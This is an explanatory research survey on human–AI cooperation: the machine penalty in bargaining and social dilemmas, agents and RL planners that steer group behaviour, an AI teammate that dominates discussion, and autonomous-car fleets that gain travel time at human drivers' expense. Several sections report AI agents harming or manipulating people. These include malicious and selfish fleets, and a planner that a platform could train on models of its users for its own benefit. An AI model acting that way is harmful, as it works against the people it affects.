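A newer experiment in Osaka did find a penalty. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had people bargain over 100 points with another person or with the language model GPT-5.4. They took turns making offers, and each delay reduced what both sides could earn. People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to a person and 38.2 to the AI. The lower offers may reflect a guess about what the AI would accept, which is different from failing to repay a favor, but the result suggests that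 people in Japan don't treat machines and people alike in every setting.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty may depend on whether the game is repeated. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from Universitat Jaume I in Spain, found no difference between human and artificial partners when people played once. When people played a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the artificial agent. They were also more likely to defect against it while expecting it to cooperate, the pattern Karpus and colleagues had found in single games.

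### Worse terms in a three-way bargain

An experiment with only two players can't show whether people would rather deal with someone else. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, therefore studied groups of three, with 2,234 participants in the final analysis. Each group divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players, or all three, could make a deal by agreeing on a division for ten seconds. A player outside the deal got nothing. Each point was worth £0.255 at the start of a round and lost value steadily, reaching zero after two minutes.

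Every player was human, but the screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI". Players did not know their own labels, so a label could affect a player's earnings only through how others treated that player.

In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned an average of £0.725 per round and those labeled Human earned £0.879, a gap of about 18%. Players labeled AI were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for the others. When they were included, they received £0.873 on average, compared with £0.996. Multiplying how often players were included by what they then received gives the gap per round:

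$$0.882 \times 0.996 - 0.835 \times 0.873 \approx 0.150$$

This is slightly below the difference between the two averages because it gives every round equal weight. The terms differed by £0.123, which accounts for about £0.106 of the gap at the average rate of inclusion. The difference in inclusion accounts for the remaining £0.044, approximately. These amounts match the 71% from worse terms and 29% from exclusion that Godazgar and colleagues report.

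The difference appeared in the opening offers. Players labeled Human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.33 points to the Human and 2.39 to the AI. Players labeled AI showed the same bias, offering 3.23 points to the Human and 2.58 to the AI. Even when all three players accepted a deal, those labeled AI got less. The gap did not clearly change over the ten rounds, although the groups stayed together throughout.

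The label affected how groups divided the money more than how much they earned in total. Players in groups labeled entirely AI averaged £0.768 per round, about 5% less than the £0.805 in groups labeled entirely Human. The earnings gap within mixed groups was larger when two of the three players had the Human label (£0.223) than when one did (£0.117).

The experiment does not show why people offered less. They may have expected an AI to accept less, or felt that it deserved less. Because people made all the decisions, the results isolate the effect of the label but don't show how well a real AI would bargain. Depending on its skill, a real AI might make up some of the loss or add to it.

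### When a person receives the machine's earnings

Companies and individuals increasingly use agents to negotiate for them. Taking points from such an agent harms whoever it represents, though it may seem harmless to take them from a program whose earnings nobody receives.

Telling people that someone benefits from a machine's earnings has not reliably stopped them from exploiting it. In one version of a repeated trust game, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also found exploitation, even though their artificial agent acted on behalf of a human.

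Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that their members might include AI agents, and others that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The earnings gap was £0.160 per round in the first case and £0.148 in the second. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers could not quite rule out an effect of the smallest size they considered important.

Fu and colleagues found that people accepted more low offers from an AI agent when its earnings could go to another participant. In this version of their experiment, there was a 50% chance that a participant's pay would depend on what an AI agent had earned in bargaining with someone else. When the AI offered people less than half the points, they accepted 97.6% of the time, compared with 86.0% when its earnings went to nobody and 85.3% when such offers came from other people. Their own opening offers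 to the AI hardly changed, averaging 38.3 points.

People may have accepted offers more often because rejecting a low one, which normally punishes whoever made it, could here punish an innocent person. Opening offers may have stayed the same because the link to another person was easy to miss. Participants were told only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so they had to work out that their generosity could help someone else. The study was small, with 26 people in each version, and its main test of acceptance rates counted several decisions by the same person as separate observations.

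### When the penalty shrinks

An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, so it may fail to win cooperation in return. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested this with 1,152 people and agents built on language models. Participants played multiple rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before each choice. They knew whether each partner was a person or a machine. The researchers instructed some agents to be selfish, some to help the human partner, and some to be fair, which meant weighing their own interest against the shared one and slightly favoring their own.

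People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as others did with human partners, but significantly less with the helpful and selfish agents. They rated the helpful agents as more trustworthy than humans, but this trust did not lead them to cooperate in return. Participants who had played with fair agents gave the highest guesses of how often others in their position had cooperated. Those who had played with helpful agents were split between expecting others to return the kindness and expecting them to exploit it.

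The fair agents sometimes broke a promise to cooperate, which the helpful agents never did. Of the three types, people cooperated most with the fair agents. This doesn't show that breaking promises increases cooperation, because the types also differed in what they wrote and how they reasoned.

Conversation may also remove the penalty. When Anwar and Georgalos let people chat before every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more often with GPT-5.2 than with another person. The difference was borderline statistically significant and was no longer detectable in the last three of the seven games. The comparison is imperfect because people had 120 seconds to chat with the model but 40 with a human partner, and most sessions for the two groups took place at different universities.

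Without chat, GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating almost every time, but about 40% of participants played in a way that best fitted a strategy of always defecting. They may have been exploiting the model, but the experiment had no human pairs without chat for comparison. It therefore shows no penalty when people could talk, but can't show that talking removed one. GPT-5.2 also punished defection for longer than people did, so it was not easy to exploit.

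The penalty can also disappear when people can't see what each player does. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 people played in groups of three humans and one bot, labeled on screen as either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, who saw only the total. Average contributions under the two labels were equivalent to within 5 tokens.

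Participants had little opportunity to penalize the AI alone. Each token in the pot returned 0.375 tokens to every player, so a participant who held one back to keep it from the bot would have taken twice as much from the two other people combined. Participants may also have hardly noticed the bot, since their contributions did not differ significantly whether it gave everything, matched the group or gave nothing. If they could not detect how the fourth player behaved, they had little reason to care whether it was a machine. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings with anonymous group feedback.

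### The cost of disclosure

A machine can avoid the penalty if people take it for a human, as *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* showed in 2019. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and varied both the partner and its label. The bots used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes continued defection.

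Bots kept people cooperating at a steady rate, while cooperation between humans declined over the game. But people cooperated less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was one. Telling people that their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, enough to cancel the bots' advantage.

The label made no significant difference in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people who thought they faced a bot cooperated less even when the partner had made the same moves. Neither experience with a cooperative bot nor advice removed this bias. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but these participants behaved much like those who had not been told this.

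A penalty of this kind can also make the machine less cooperative. S++ keeps a target payoff, which starts at the level of mutual cooperation and falls when people defect. As the target falls, the algorithm becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. A learning system that people regularly exploit may therefore cooperate less with everyone, including those who would have treated it well.

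People cooperated with the fair agents and GPT-5.2 at least as often as with humans, although they knew they were dealing with machines. Disclosure therefore doesn't have to reduce cooperation. Both kinds of agent could talk with their partners in ordinary language, which S++ can't do.

It is also hard to get people's consent to hide a machine's identity. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that asking someone to let a machine pass as human would reveal that it is a machine, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. Karpus and colleagues warn that people who are unsure whether they face a person or a machine might start to treat other people worse.

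### Cautious cars and assertive ones

Drivers can exploit a cautious car by pulling out in front of it or refusing to let it in. Wang and colleagues, citing two earlier studies, say that human drivers deny autonomous vehicles the right of way at junctions more often than they deny it to other people. In the LMU Munich press release *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy says that if nobody lets autonomous cars join the traffic, "they will create their own traffic jams on ...".

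A car could discourage this by punishing drivers who do it. The 2019 study by Cooper and colleagues used the idea of a Stackelberg punishment, in which a player picks the behavior that punishes the other side enough while giving up as little as possible itself, assuming that the other side makes a best response. In the lane-change game, a driver who pushes ahead of a yielding car gets 3 instead of 2. If the car then refuses to yield in the next two encounters, the driver's best response is to yield and get 1 each time instead of 2. The driver loses 2 in total, which is more than the 1 gained by pushing ahead. The car gets 3 in each of those encounters, so it loses nothing by punishing the driver unless the driver refuses to yield and they collide.

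Cooper and colleagues tested such a policy with people and a virtual autonomous car and found that it discouraged bullying. The effect may not last, since Sagheb and colleagues cite the same study as a case in which robots quickly lost their influence. On a real road, the punishment would also have to reach the right person, and a driver may never meet the same car again. However, a large fleet running the same software could give drivers a reason to treat its cars as one player.

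Waymo has changed how its cars drive, though not necessarily to deter exploitation. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), in *The Wall Street Journal*, describes how the cars used to wait when another car reached a stop sign at the same moment, and reliably let other drivers in. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", which he said was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco because cars that are too passive become disruptive.

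The article's examples of the new style are anecdotes. One driver saw two Waymos change lanes at the same time in a tunnel, and a pedestrian said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he passed in front of it. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. These incidents fit a change that the company confirms, but they don't show how common such behavior is. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers, but that figure doesn't separate the new style from the old.

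Bindley compares the cars to a rule-follower tired of people taking advantage, but doesn't say how many drivers took advantage of them. Ludwick's example was a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. In that situation, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get around the truck. A car can get stuck this way even if no other driver tries to exploit it.

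## Can a few agents change how a whole group of people behaves?

Drivers who often meet assertive autonomous cars may get used to giving way and start doing it more often with everyone. Whether a minority of agents can shift a population like this depends on the game people are playing and how they learn. Mathematical models give exact conditions for this, but experiments with groups of people only partly match them.

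### Agents that never change

Replicator dynamics is a model of how behaviors spread in a very large population. In the model, people meet at random and stick to one option for a while, and then some switch to whichever option is earning more. An option spreads if it earns more than the alternative, and the bigger the difference, the faster it spreads.

Guo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents*, added agents whose behavior is fixed. Let $y$ be the number of agents per person, so $y = 0.5$ means that a third of the population are agents. Let $x$ be the share of people who cooperate, which means hunting the stag in a stag hunt and yielding in chicken. The agents cooperate with a fixed probability $a$. The chance that a random opponent cooperates is then

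$$z = \frac{x + ya}{1+y}$$

Write $R$ for the payoff when both players cooperate, $P$ when both defect, $S$ for cooperating alone and $T$ for defecting alone. The advantage of cooperating, and the rate at which $x$ changes, are

$$\pi_C - \pi_D = z(R-T) + (1-z)(S-P), \qquad \dot{x} = \frac{x(1-x)}{1+y}\,(\pi_C - \pi_D)$$

In this version, people copy only other people, so the agents matter only because they change what each option earns. The two options earn the same when

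$$x^* = \hat{x} + y(\hat{x} - a), \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{P-S}{R+P-T-S}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the balance point without agents. In this formula, agents push the balance point away from their own behavior. The effect on people depends on whether they move toward the balance point or away from it.

In a stag hunt, for example, suppose two hunters who go for the stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes for it alone gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 3. If a share $z$ of opponents hunt the stag, hunting it earns $4z$ on average, which beats hunting hares only if $z$ is above 75%. If 65% of people start out hunting the stag, they average 2.6, less than the 3 they would get from hares. Some of them switch to hares, which makes the stag an even worse choice for the rest, and eventually everyone hunts hares.

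If a third of the population are agents that always hunt the stag, the chance of meeting a stag hunter is $(0.65 + 0.5)/1.5$, or 77%, and hunting the stag earns 3.07 on average. People then switch to hunting the stag until they all do, and each earns 4. The agents lower the tipping point from 75% of people to 62.5%, just below the 65% who hunted the stag at the start.

The number of agents needed depends heavily on how many people hunt the stag at first. If almost nobody does, agents have to make up three quarters of the population to get people to switch. The agents can leave once more than 75% of people hunt the stag, because those people then have enough partners among themselves to carry on.

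The lane-change game, an illustrative version of Chicken, gives each driver 2 if both yield and 0 if they crash. If only one goes, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 1. Yielding and going have the same expected payoff when half of all opponents yield. People move toward this balance because an option chosen by fewer than half has the higher payoff. If some members of the population never yield, people compensate by yielding more.

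| Agents | Share of the population | People who yield | Average payoff to a person | Average payoff to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 1.5 | |
| Never yield | One third | 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Never yield | One half | 100% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Never yield | Two thirds | 100% | 1.33 | 1 |
| Always yield | One third | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always yield | Two thirds | 0% | 2 | 1.67 |

People therefore yield less when agents yield more. Human yielding rises from 50% to 75% when a third of the population is agents that never yield, and falls to 25% when the same share always yields. People's average payoff stays at 1.5 in both cases. With never-yielding agents, people crash half as often but give up priority more often, and the two effects cancel out. People's average payoff falls only when never-yielding agents exceed half of the population, because by then people always yield and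 can't compensate any further. Beyond that point, the agents do even worse than people, because they keep crashing into one another unless they can recognize each other.

These results assume that people can't tell agents from other people. If they could, they would yield to every agent that never yields and play as before among themselves. With agents making up a third of the population, a person would then average 1.33 and an agent 2. So in this example, the agents gain from never yielding only if people recognize them, and people are then worse off.

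### When defecting always pays more

In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the advantage of cooperating is $3z - (5z + 1 - z) = -1 - z$, where $z$ is the chance of meeting a cooperator. This is negative for every $z$. Agents that always cooperate raise $z$, which makes defecting more attractive because defectors have more partners to exploit. Guo and colleagues prove that fixed agents can change how fast people reach universal defection but can't prevent it.

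The result changes if people also copy the agents. In a second version of the model, a person compares payoffs with a random member of the population, human or agent, and copies that member's choice with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-K(\pi_{\text{other}} - \pi_{\text{own}})}}$$

When $K$ is large, people copy only those who are doing better, and cooperative agents again have almost no effect in the prisoner's dilemma. When $K$ is small, people often copy others regardless of payoffs. Because the agents never copy people, the numbers of people switching in each direction at $K = 0$ balance only at $x = a$. People therefore end up cooperating exactly as often as the agents do, however few agents there are.

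In the game of chicken, agents that rarely yield get people to yield more if people follow payoffs closely, but agents that usually yield work better if people copy others with less regard for payoffs. Anyone who wanted to use agents to make drivers more considerate would first have to find out which of these better describes how drivers learn.

Agents can also respond to what people do. *AI Agents That Mirror Human Behavior Can Shift Groups Toward Cooperation* (2026) describes a simulation by Christoph Adami and a colleague at Michigan State University in which players decided whether to contribute to a shared pool. Agents that always contributed had essentially no effect on the simulated players. Agents that copied the players' behavior made cooperation easier to reach, because a player who contributed could expect more contributions in return. When the players controlled the agents, they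 had the agents contribute and kept their own money, and cooperation fell below its level without agents.

In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment with real people, the bot's generosity made no significant difference, which gives some support to the finding about agents that always contribute.

### How many bots it takes

In practice, people deal mostly with the same neighbors, colleagues or contacts rather than meeting at random, and cooperators can do well in such a network if they are next to one another. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) calculated how many bots would help cooperators. In their main model, each member has $k$ neighbors, and cooperating costs $c$ and gives the other player $b$. People copy successful human neighbors but not bots.

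Without bots, this network favors cooperation only if $b/c$ is greater than $k$. When it isn't, the smallest share of bots that makes cooperators the majority in the long run is

$$\text{responsive bots: } \frac{(c/b)k - 1}{k-1} \qquad\qquad \text{neutral bots: } \frac{(c/b)k-1}{(c/b)(k-1)}$$

Responsive bots reward cooperators and give defectors nothing, much like tit-for-tat, while neutral bots give nothing to anyone. If $k = 4$ and cooperators give up two sevenths of the benefit they provide, the formulas require about 5% responsive bots or 17% neutral ones.

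A bot that does nothing can help cooperation because it takes up a place that a defector might have filled, leaving cooperators with fewer neighbors who exploit them. But with too many bots, cooperators can no longer form clusters or convert the defectors next to them. In simulated networks of 800 members, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network and fell beyond that.

The minimum share only raises the proportion of cooperators above half, and the best share leaves out the cost of the bots, so neither figure gives the cheapest way to steer a population. Fu, Chen and Christakis say the trade-off between the cost and results of steering still needs research. They derived their formulas for weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly affect whom people copy.

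Where agents sit in a network may matter more than how many there are. Guo and colleagues simulated networks with thousands of members, a few of whom had far more connections than the rest. Ten agents raised cooperation substantially in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt when they held the best-connected positions, but had little effect when placed at random.

### Agents that reward people for demanding more

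Similar models use the ultimatum game to study how fairly people split money. They predict that people who know nothing about one another's past behavior and copy whoever earns most will end up offering almost nothing and accepting almost anything.

In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023), 10% of each person's interactions were with agents. The agents were more likely to accept higher offers, which gave people a reason to offer more. When making an offer, an agent estimated the least that the person would accept and offered that, so people could earn more by demanding more.

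The simulations ended in one of three ways, depending on where people started. In the first, people became as fair as the agents were meant to make them. In the second, they stayed as unfair as they would have been without agents. In the third, which nobody intended, they made offers that agents would accept but demanded so much that they rejected every offer from another person.

This last outcome is a trap. Once people reject all of one another's offers, they lose nothing with other people by demanding even more, and they earn more from agents. Offering another person slightly more doesn't help either, because the offer is still too low. In the simulations, people stayed stuck, making no deals in the 90% of interactions that didn't involve an agent. The agents caused this by setting their threshold too low, at 25%. When they instead accepted about half of the offers at 50%, the trap disappeared.

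The agents also have to draw the line sharply. Let $f(p)$ be the chance that an agent accepts an offer of $p$, and $\gamma$ the share of interactions that involve agents. Raising an offer wins more acceptances from agents but gives away money in every deal, including those with people who would have accepted less. At the fair outcome $r^*$, the gain and the loss balance:

$$(1-r^*)\,f'(r^*) = f(r^*) + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

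The last term is 1 if half of all interactions involve agents and 9 if a tenth do, so agents have to be less tolerant when there are fewer of them. With a threshold of 25% and agents in a tenth of interactions, the condition is that agents accept at least about 93% of offers of 30 cents on the dollar and at most about 7% of offers of 20 cents.

Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, modelled people with fixed roles, like those of employers and job applicants. The model had 100 human proposers, who could offer 50% or 10%, and 100 human receivers. AI receivers that refused low offers increased fairness much more than AI proposers that always offered half. A proposer that always offers half gives receivers no reason to insist on fairness, because a receiver who would accept 10% gets half anyway.

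When people copied one another almost regardless of payoffs, a single strict AI receiver was enough to make both human groups fair. When they nearly always copied whoever earned more, it took about 58 such receivers. An AI proposer that offered half only to receivers who would refuse anything less required fewer agents, because it rewarded receivers for insisting on fairness. However, the model assumes this agent knows in advance what each receiver will accept.

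Both papers on fairness are purely theoretical. They assume that people learn by copying better-paid neighbors, but real people reject unfair offers even without an agent to teach them.

### Noisy bots in networks of people

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested a few bots on 4,000 people. Each game had a network of 20 positions. Players chose one of three colors and could change it at any time. The group's goal was for no two neighbors to have the same color, but players saw only their neighbors' colors. They had five minutes and earned more if the group finished faster.

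A group can get stuck when every player has chosen the color least common among their neighbors but some neighbors still match. No player can reduce their own matches by changing color, so someone has to switch to a color that matches more of their neighbors before the group can finish.

In 180 of the 230 games, three bots replaced three people. The bots chose the color that caused the fewest conflicts with their neighbors, but picked at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put them in the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones, which made nine combinations with 20 games each.

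Only one combination clearly helped. With bots that acted randomly 10% of the time and sat in the best-connected positions, groups solved 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 for groups without bots. The median time fell from 232.4 to 103.1 seconds. This difference is large, but its p-value of 0.015 would not pass a strict correction for the nine comparisons made. A test across all the groups did show that they differed (p = 0.024).

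The bots also changed how people behaved toward one another. Bots without randomness made the people around them more rigid, which prolonged conflicts that those people couldn't resolve. Bots that were random 30% of the time made the whole network erratic. When bots were random 10% of the time, people in central positions experimented more and people at the edges less, and such conflicts became shorter even between people who had no connection to a bot. The more random the bots were, the less satisfied players were with their neighbors, so they did not experience the randomness as helpful.

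In another 20 games with 340 people, the researchers told players about the bots, and the groups finished about as quickly as those that weren't told. This differs from the machine penalty in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because everyone in the color game wanted the same result and nobody could gain by exploiting a bot.

It is harder to get people to cooperate when they have to give something up. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), bots increased cooperation by changing who was connected to whom. Even one simple bot could do this, including when people knew it was a bot.

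### Planners that learned from models of people

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program to find its own way of rearranging the connections between people. The program was a planner that observed the whole group but did not play. Groups of 16 people played 15 rounds. In each round, a person could pay $0.05 per neighbor to give every neighbor $0.10, or pay nothing. The planner then recommended connections to make or break, and people could refuse.

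The planner trained with simulated players modeled on human groups that had played without it. Groups in all conditions began with an average cooperation rate of about 70%.

| Source of recommendations | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None, links stayed fixed | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random | 13 | 57.0% |
| Rule that groups cooperators together | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

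Earlier methods cut defectors off from cooperators. The learned planner instead connected many defectors to cooperators early in the game, though it did more to protect cooperators later. It almost always recommended breaking links between two defectors. Defectors ended up at the edge of the network with a few neighbors, nearly all of whom cooperated.

To check that this strategy explained the result, McKee and colleagues wrote it as a simple rule based only on the round and who had cooperated. In 14 new groups, the rule worked about as well as the neural network. Because the planner's groups also had many links, the researchers tested two more planners that created a similar or higher number of links without regard to who cooperated. Cooperation fell under both. These tests make it unlikely that the planner succeeded only because its groups played later than the groups whose data it was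 trained on.

Under the planner, defectors on average never earned less than cooperators, so replicator dynamics would predict that defection spreads, but cooperation rose. McKee and colleagues suggest that people also care about fairness and conform to those around them. Their explanation is closer to the version of Guo and colleagues' model in which people copy others without paying much attention to payoffs, and in which cooperative agents can increase cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma.

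A planner that controls money has more power, because people can't refuse its decisions. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested one on 160 groups of four. In each of up to 40 rounds, the planner divided a common pool among the players, who could keep their share or return some of it. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, up to a maximum pool of 200. If the planner handed out everything, the group had to return $1/1.4$, or 71%, to keep the pool from shrinking.

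The obvious ways of dividing the pool failed. When shares were equal, people could return nothing and still receive as much as everyone else, and the pool usually collapsed. When shares were proportional to what each person had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round and so had nothing to return. Of these games, 60% lasted to the end, but none with all four players still taking part.

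The learned planner, which had also trained on neural networks that imitated people, produced about 150% more total earnings than the proportional method. It also reduced inequality, with a Gini coefficient (0 when everyone has the same) of a little over 0.2, compared with almost 0.4 under the proportional method. With the learned planner, 65% of games lasted to the end, and more than half of those still had all four players.

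The planner often cut people off for returning too little, but soon let them back in. It also adjusted its generosity to the size of the pool. Koster and colleagues then used the same principles to build a simpler rule that people could understand. This rule sustained the pool about as well as the planner did, and players liked it more.

In both cases the planner's goal was largely to raise the players' own earnings, and the researchers could check whether it had. The same method would work with a different reward, so a platform could train a planner on models of its users to increase something that benefits the platform. The forgiving strategy toward defectors shows that such a planner may find approaches its designers did not expect.

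### What an AI teammate does to the people around it

A single agent can also change a group without anyone intending it. Nixon, Choi and colleagues studied this at the University of California, Irvine, in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026). According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), students spent about 18 minutes in a text chat deciding whether to send a rescue team for a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students, and 16 had two students and an AI teammate built on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and given the persona of a fellow student.

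The AI wrote more than anyone else in each of its 16 groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students'. The researchers used software to measure how much people's messages picked up on what others had said. The table gives the averages for students.

| | With an AI teammate | All human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness to others | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Effect on what others said | 0.068 | 0.099 |
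| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

Responsiveness was about a third lower in the groups with an AI. Students in those groups also felt that members had less equal influence. The difference in belonging was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. The gaps did not grow during the conversation, so whatever caused them was present from the start.

The main weakness is that the groups with an AI had two students and the others had three. Two people may talk differently from three even without a machine. A fairer test would add groups of two students alone, or groups of three students plus an AI. In groups where the AI took up more of the conversation, students felt less valued (r = −0.52), but this correlation comes from 16 groups, and the researchers did not vary how much the AI talked. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) adds that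 results from a small model with one fixed persona are weak evidence about AI teammates in general, and that the study had no strong measure of decision quality.

Other work supports this. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, found that GPT-4 teammates dominated discussions and were socially detached. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports two randomized experiments in which exposure to an AI changed how the human members spoke to one another and how far they shared an understanding of the task.

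It is unclear whether people who work with an AI teammate come, over time, to respond to one another as much as people in all-human teams do. *Out of sync* (2026) followed 17 student teams that worked with the same AI teammate for five weeks. Nine teams had a version that questioned quick agreement, and eight had a supportive one. The study can compare the two versions with each other but not with all-human teams, since every team had an AI.

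## Do people lose when machines on the road coordinate with one another?

In the lane-change game, agents that never yield earn no more than people if nobody can tell agents from people, partly because the agents crash into one another. This changes if the agents can recognize each other. Suppose two agents take turns going first when they meet, so that each averages 2 per meeting instead of 0, but still never yield to people.

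When agents make up a third of the population, people yield 75% of the time. An agent then averages 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 against people, who account for two thirds of its meetings, and 2 against other agents:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 2.25 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 2 = 2.17$$

A person still averages 1.5, as they would if the agents crashed into one another.

| Agents' share of the population | Average payoff to a person | To an agent, without recognition | To an agent, with turn-taking |
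|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.17 |
| One half | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Two thirds | 1.33 | 1 | 2.33 |

Turn-taking among agents doesn't hurt people if the number of agents stays the same, but it gives owners a reason to add more agents that never yield to people. If agents can't recognize one another, they do worse than people once they make up more than half of the population, so their owners would gain by making some of them yield. If they take turns with one another, they do better than people whatever their share of the population. Once agents are the majority, each one added lowers people's average payoff, which falls toward 1.

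This is an illustration with invented payoffs, not a forecast. It assumes that people can't recognize the agents. If they could, and agents made up a third of the population, the average payoff would be 1.33 for people and 2.67 for agents.

Route choice raises a similar problem on a larger scale, because each car that takes a fast road slows everyone else on it.

### Fleets that learn in a simulated town

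*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,200 commuters in Csömör, a small town in Hungary. Each commuter had a fixed departure time and destination and chose one of three routes every day. A traffic simulator calculated how long each trip took.

The simulated people learned only from their own trips. After each trip, a person's estimated travel time for that route moved 20% of the way toward the time the trip had taken. People usually picked the route with the shortest estimated time, but sometimes chose another.

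For the first 1,000 days, all the drivers were people. Then 377 of them became autonomous cars, which learned by reinforcement learning for 3,000 days while the people's estimates stayed fixed. For the last 2,000 days, both groups learned. Each car tried to minimize a weighted sum of travel times:

$$\varphi_1 T_{\text{own}} + \varphi_2 T_{\text{fleet}} + \varphi_3 T_{\text{people}} + \varphi_4 T_{\text{all}}$$

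Here $T_{\text{own}}$ is the car's own travel time, and the other terms are average travel times for the fleet, the people and all drivers who set off within five minutes of the car. The researchers created six types of fleet by changing the weights. The table compares travel times at the end of the simulation with those before the cars arrived.

| Fleet type | What each car minimized | Change in fleet's travel time | Change in people's travel time |
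|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $T_{\text{own}}$ | −4.57% | +0.70% |
| Collaborative | $0.5\,T_{\text{own}} + 0.5\,T_{\text{fleet}}$ | −4.28% | +0.71% |
| Competitive | $2\,T_{\text{own}} - T_{\text{people}}$ | −4.59% | +0.75% |
| Social | $0.5\,T_{\text{own}} + 0.5\,T_{\text{all}}$ | −4.21% | +0.66% |
| Altruistic | $T_{\text{all}}$ | +23.06% | −0.27% |
| Malicious | $-T_{\text{people}}$ | +36.29% | +5.43% |

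In the first four cases, the fleet gained and people lost, even after people had 2,000 days to adapt. The fleet's cars crowded onto the best routes, and some people moved to worse ones. The average loss was small, since 0.7% of a 20-minute trip is about 8 seconds, but people on some routes lost more and others gained.

Coordination does not explain these gains. The cars didn't communicate, and those that counted the fleet's time as well as their own did no better than the selfish ones. The cars did have better information than the human drivers, because each could see which routes earlier drivers had taken that day. Real drivers with a navigation app would have some of this information too.

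The altruistic cars were meant to shorten everyone's trips but made the average trip 7% longer, apparently because this goal was hard to learn. The malicious cars slowed people down, especially once people began to adapt, but also made their own trips much longer. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 drivers in a different network, part of Cologne, and replaced 40 of them with malicious cars. People's trips became longer, while the cars arrived faster than before.

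### When one operator controls the fleet

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, studied deliberate coordination. In their model, 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, and one operator assigns all the autonomous cars after predicting exactly how many people will take each road. With $q_A$ and $q_B$ cars on the roads, the trips take

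$$t_A = 5\left(1 + \left(\tfrac{q_A}{500}\right)^2\right), \qquad t_B = 15\left(1 + \left(\tfrac{q_B}{800}\right)^2\right)$$

minutes. If all drivers simply took the faster road, about 755 would end up on road A and everyone's trip would take 16.4 minutes. The average could be as low as 14.8 minutes, but only with about 597 cars on road A. Trips would then take 12.1 minutes on A and 18.8 on B, so drivers on B would want to switch.

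An operator can keep some cars on the slower road if this helps the rest of its fleet. Suppose it controls half of the cars and minimizes their total travel time, while the 500 people take whichever road is faster. By the formulas, the operator should send 209 cars down road A and 291 down road B. Road A then takes 15.1 minutes and road B 17.0. The fleet averages 16.2 minutes, slightly better than 16.4, and the people, who all take road A, save much more time. Each car the operator moves to road B speeds up both its other cars and the people on road A.

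The simulated people had lasting preferences for one road or the other, so some kept taking the slower one. A small selfish fleet exploited this by sending all its cars down the faster road, which saved the fleet time and slowed people down. In moderate traffic, once the fleet exceeded about 25% of all cars, both groups gained, and people gained more. In light traffic, a larger selfish fleet did more harm to people, and in very heavy traffic the fleet could gain little.

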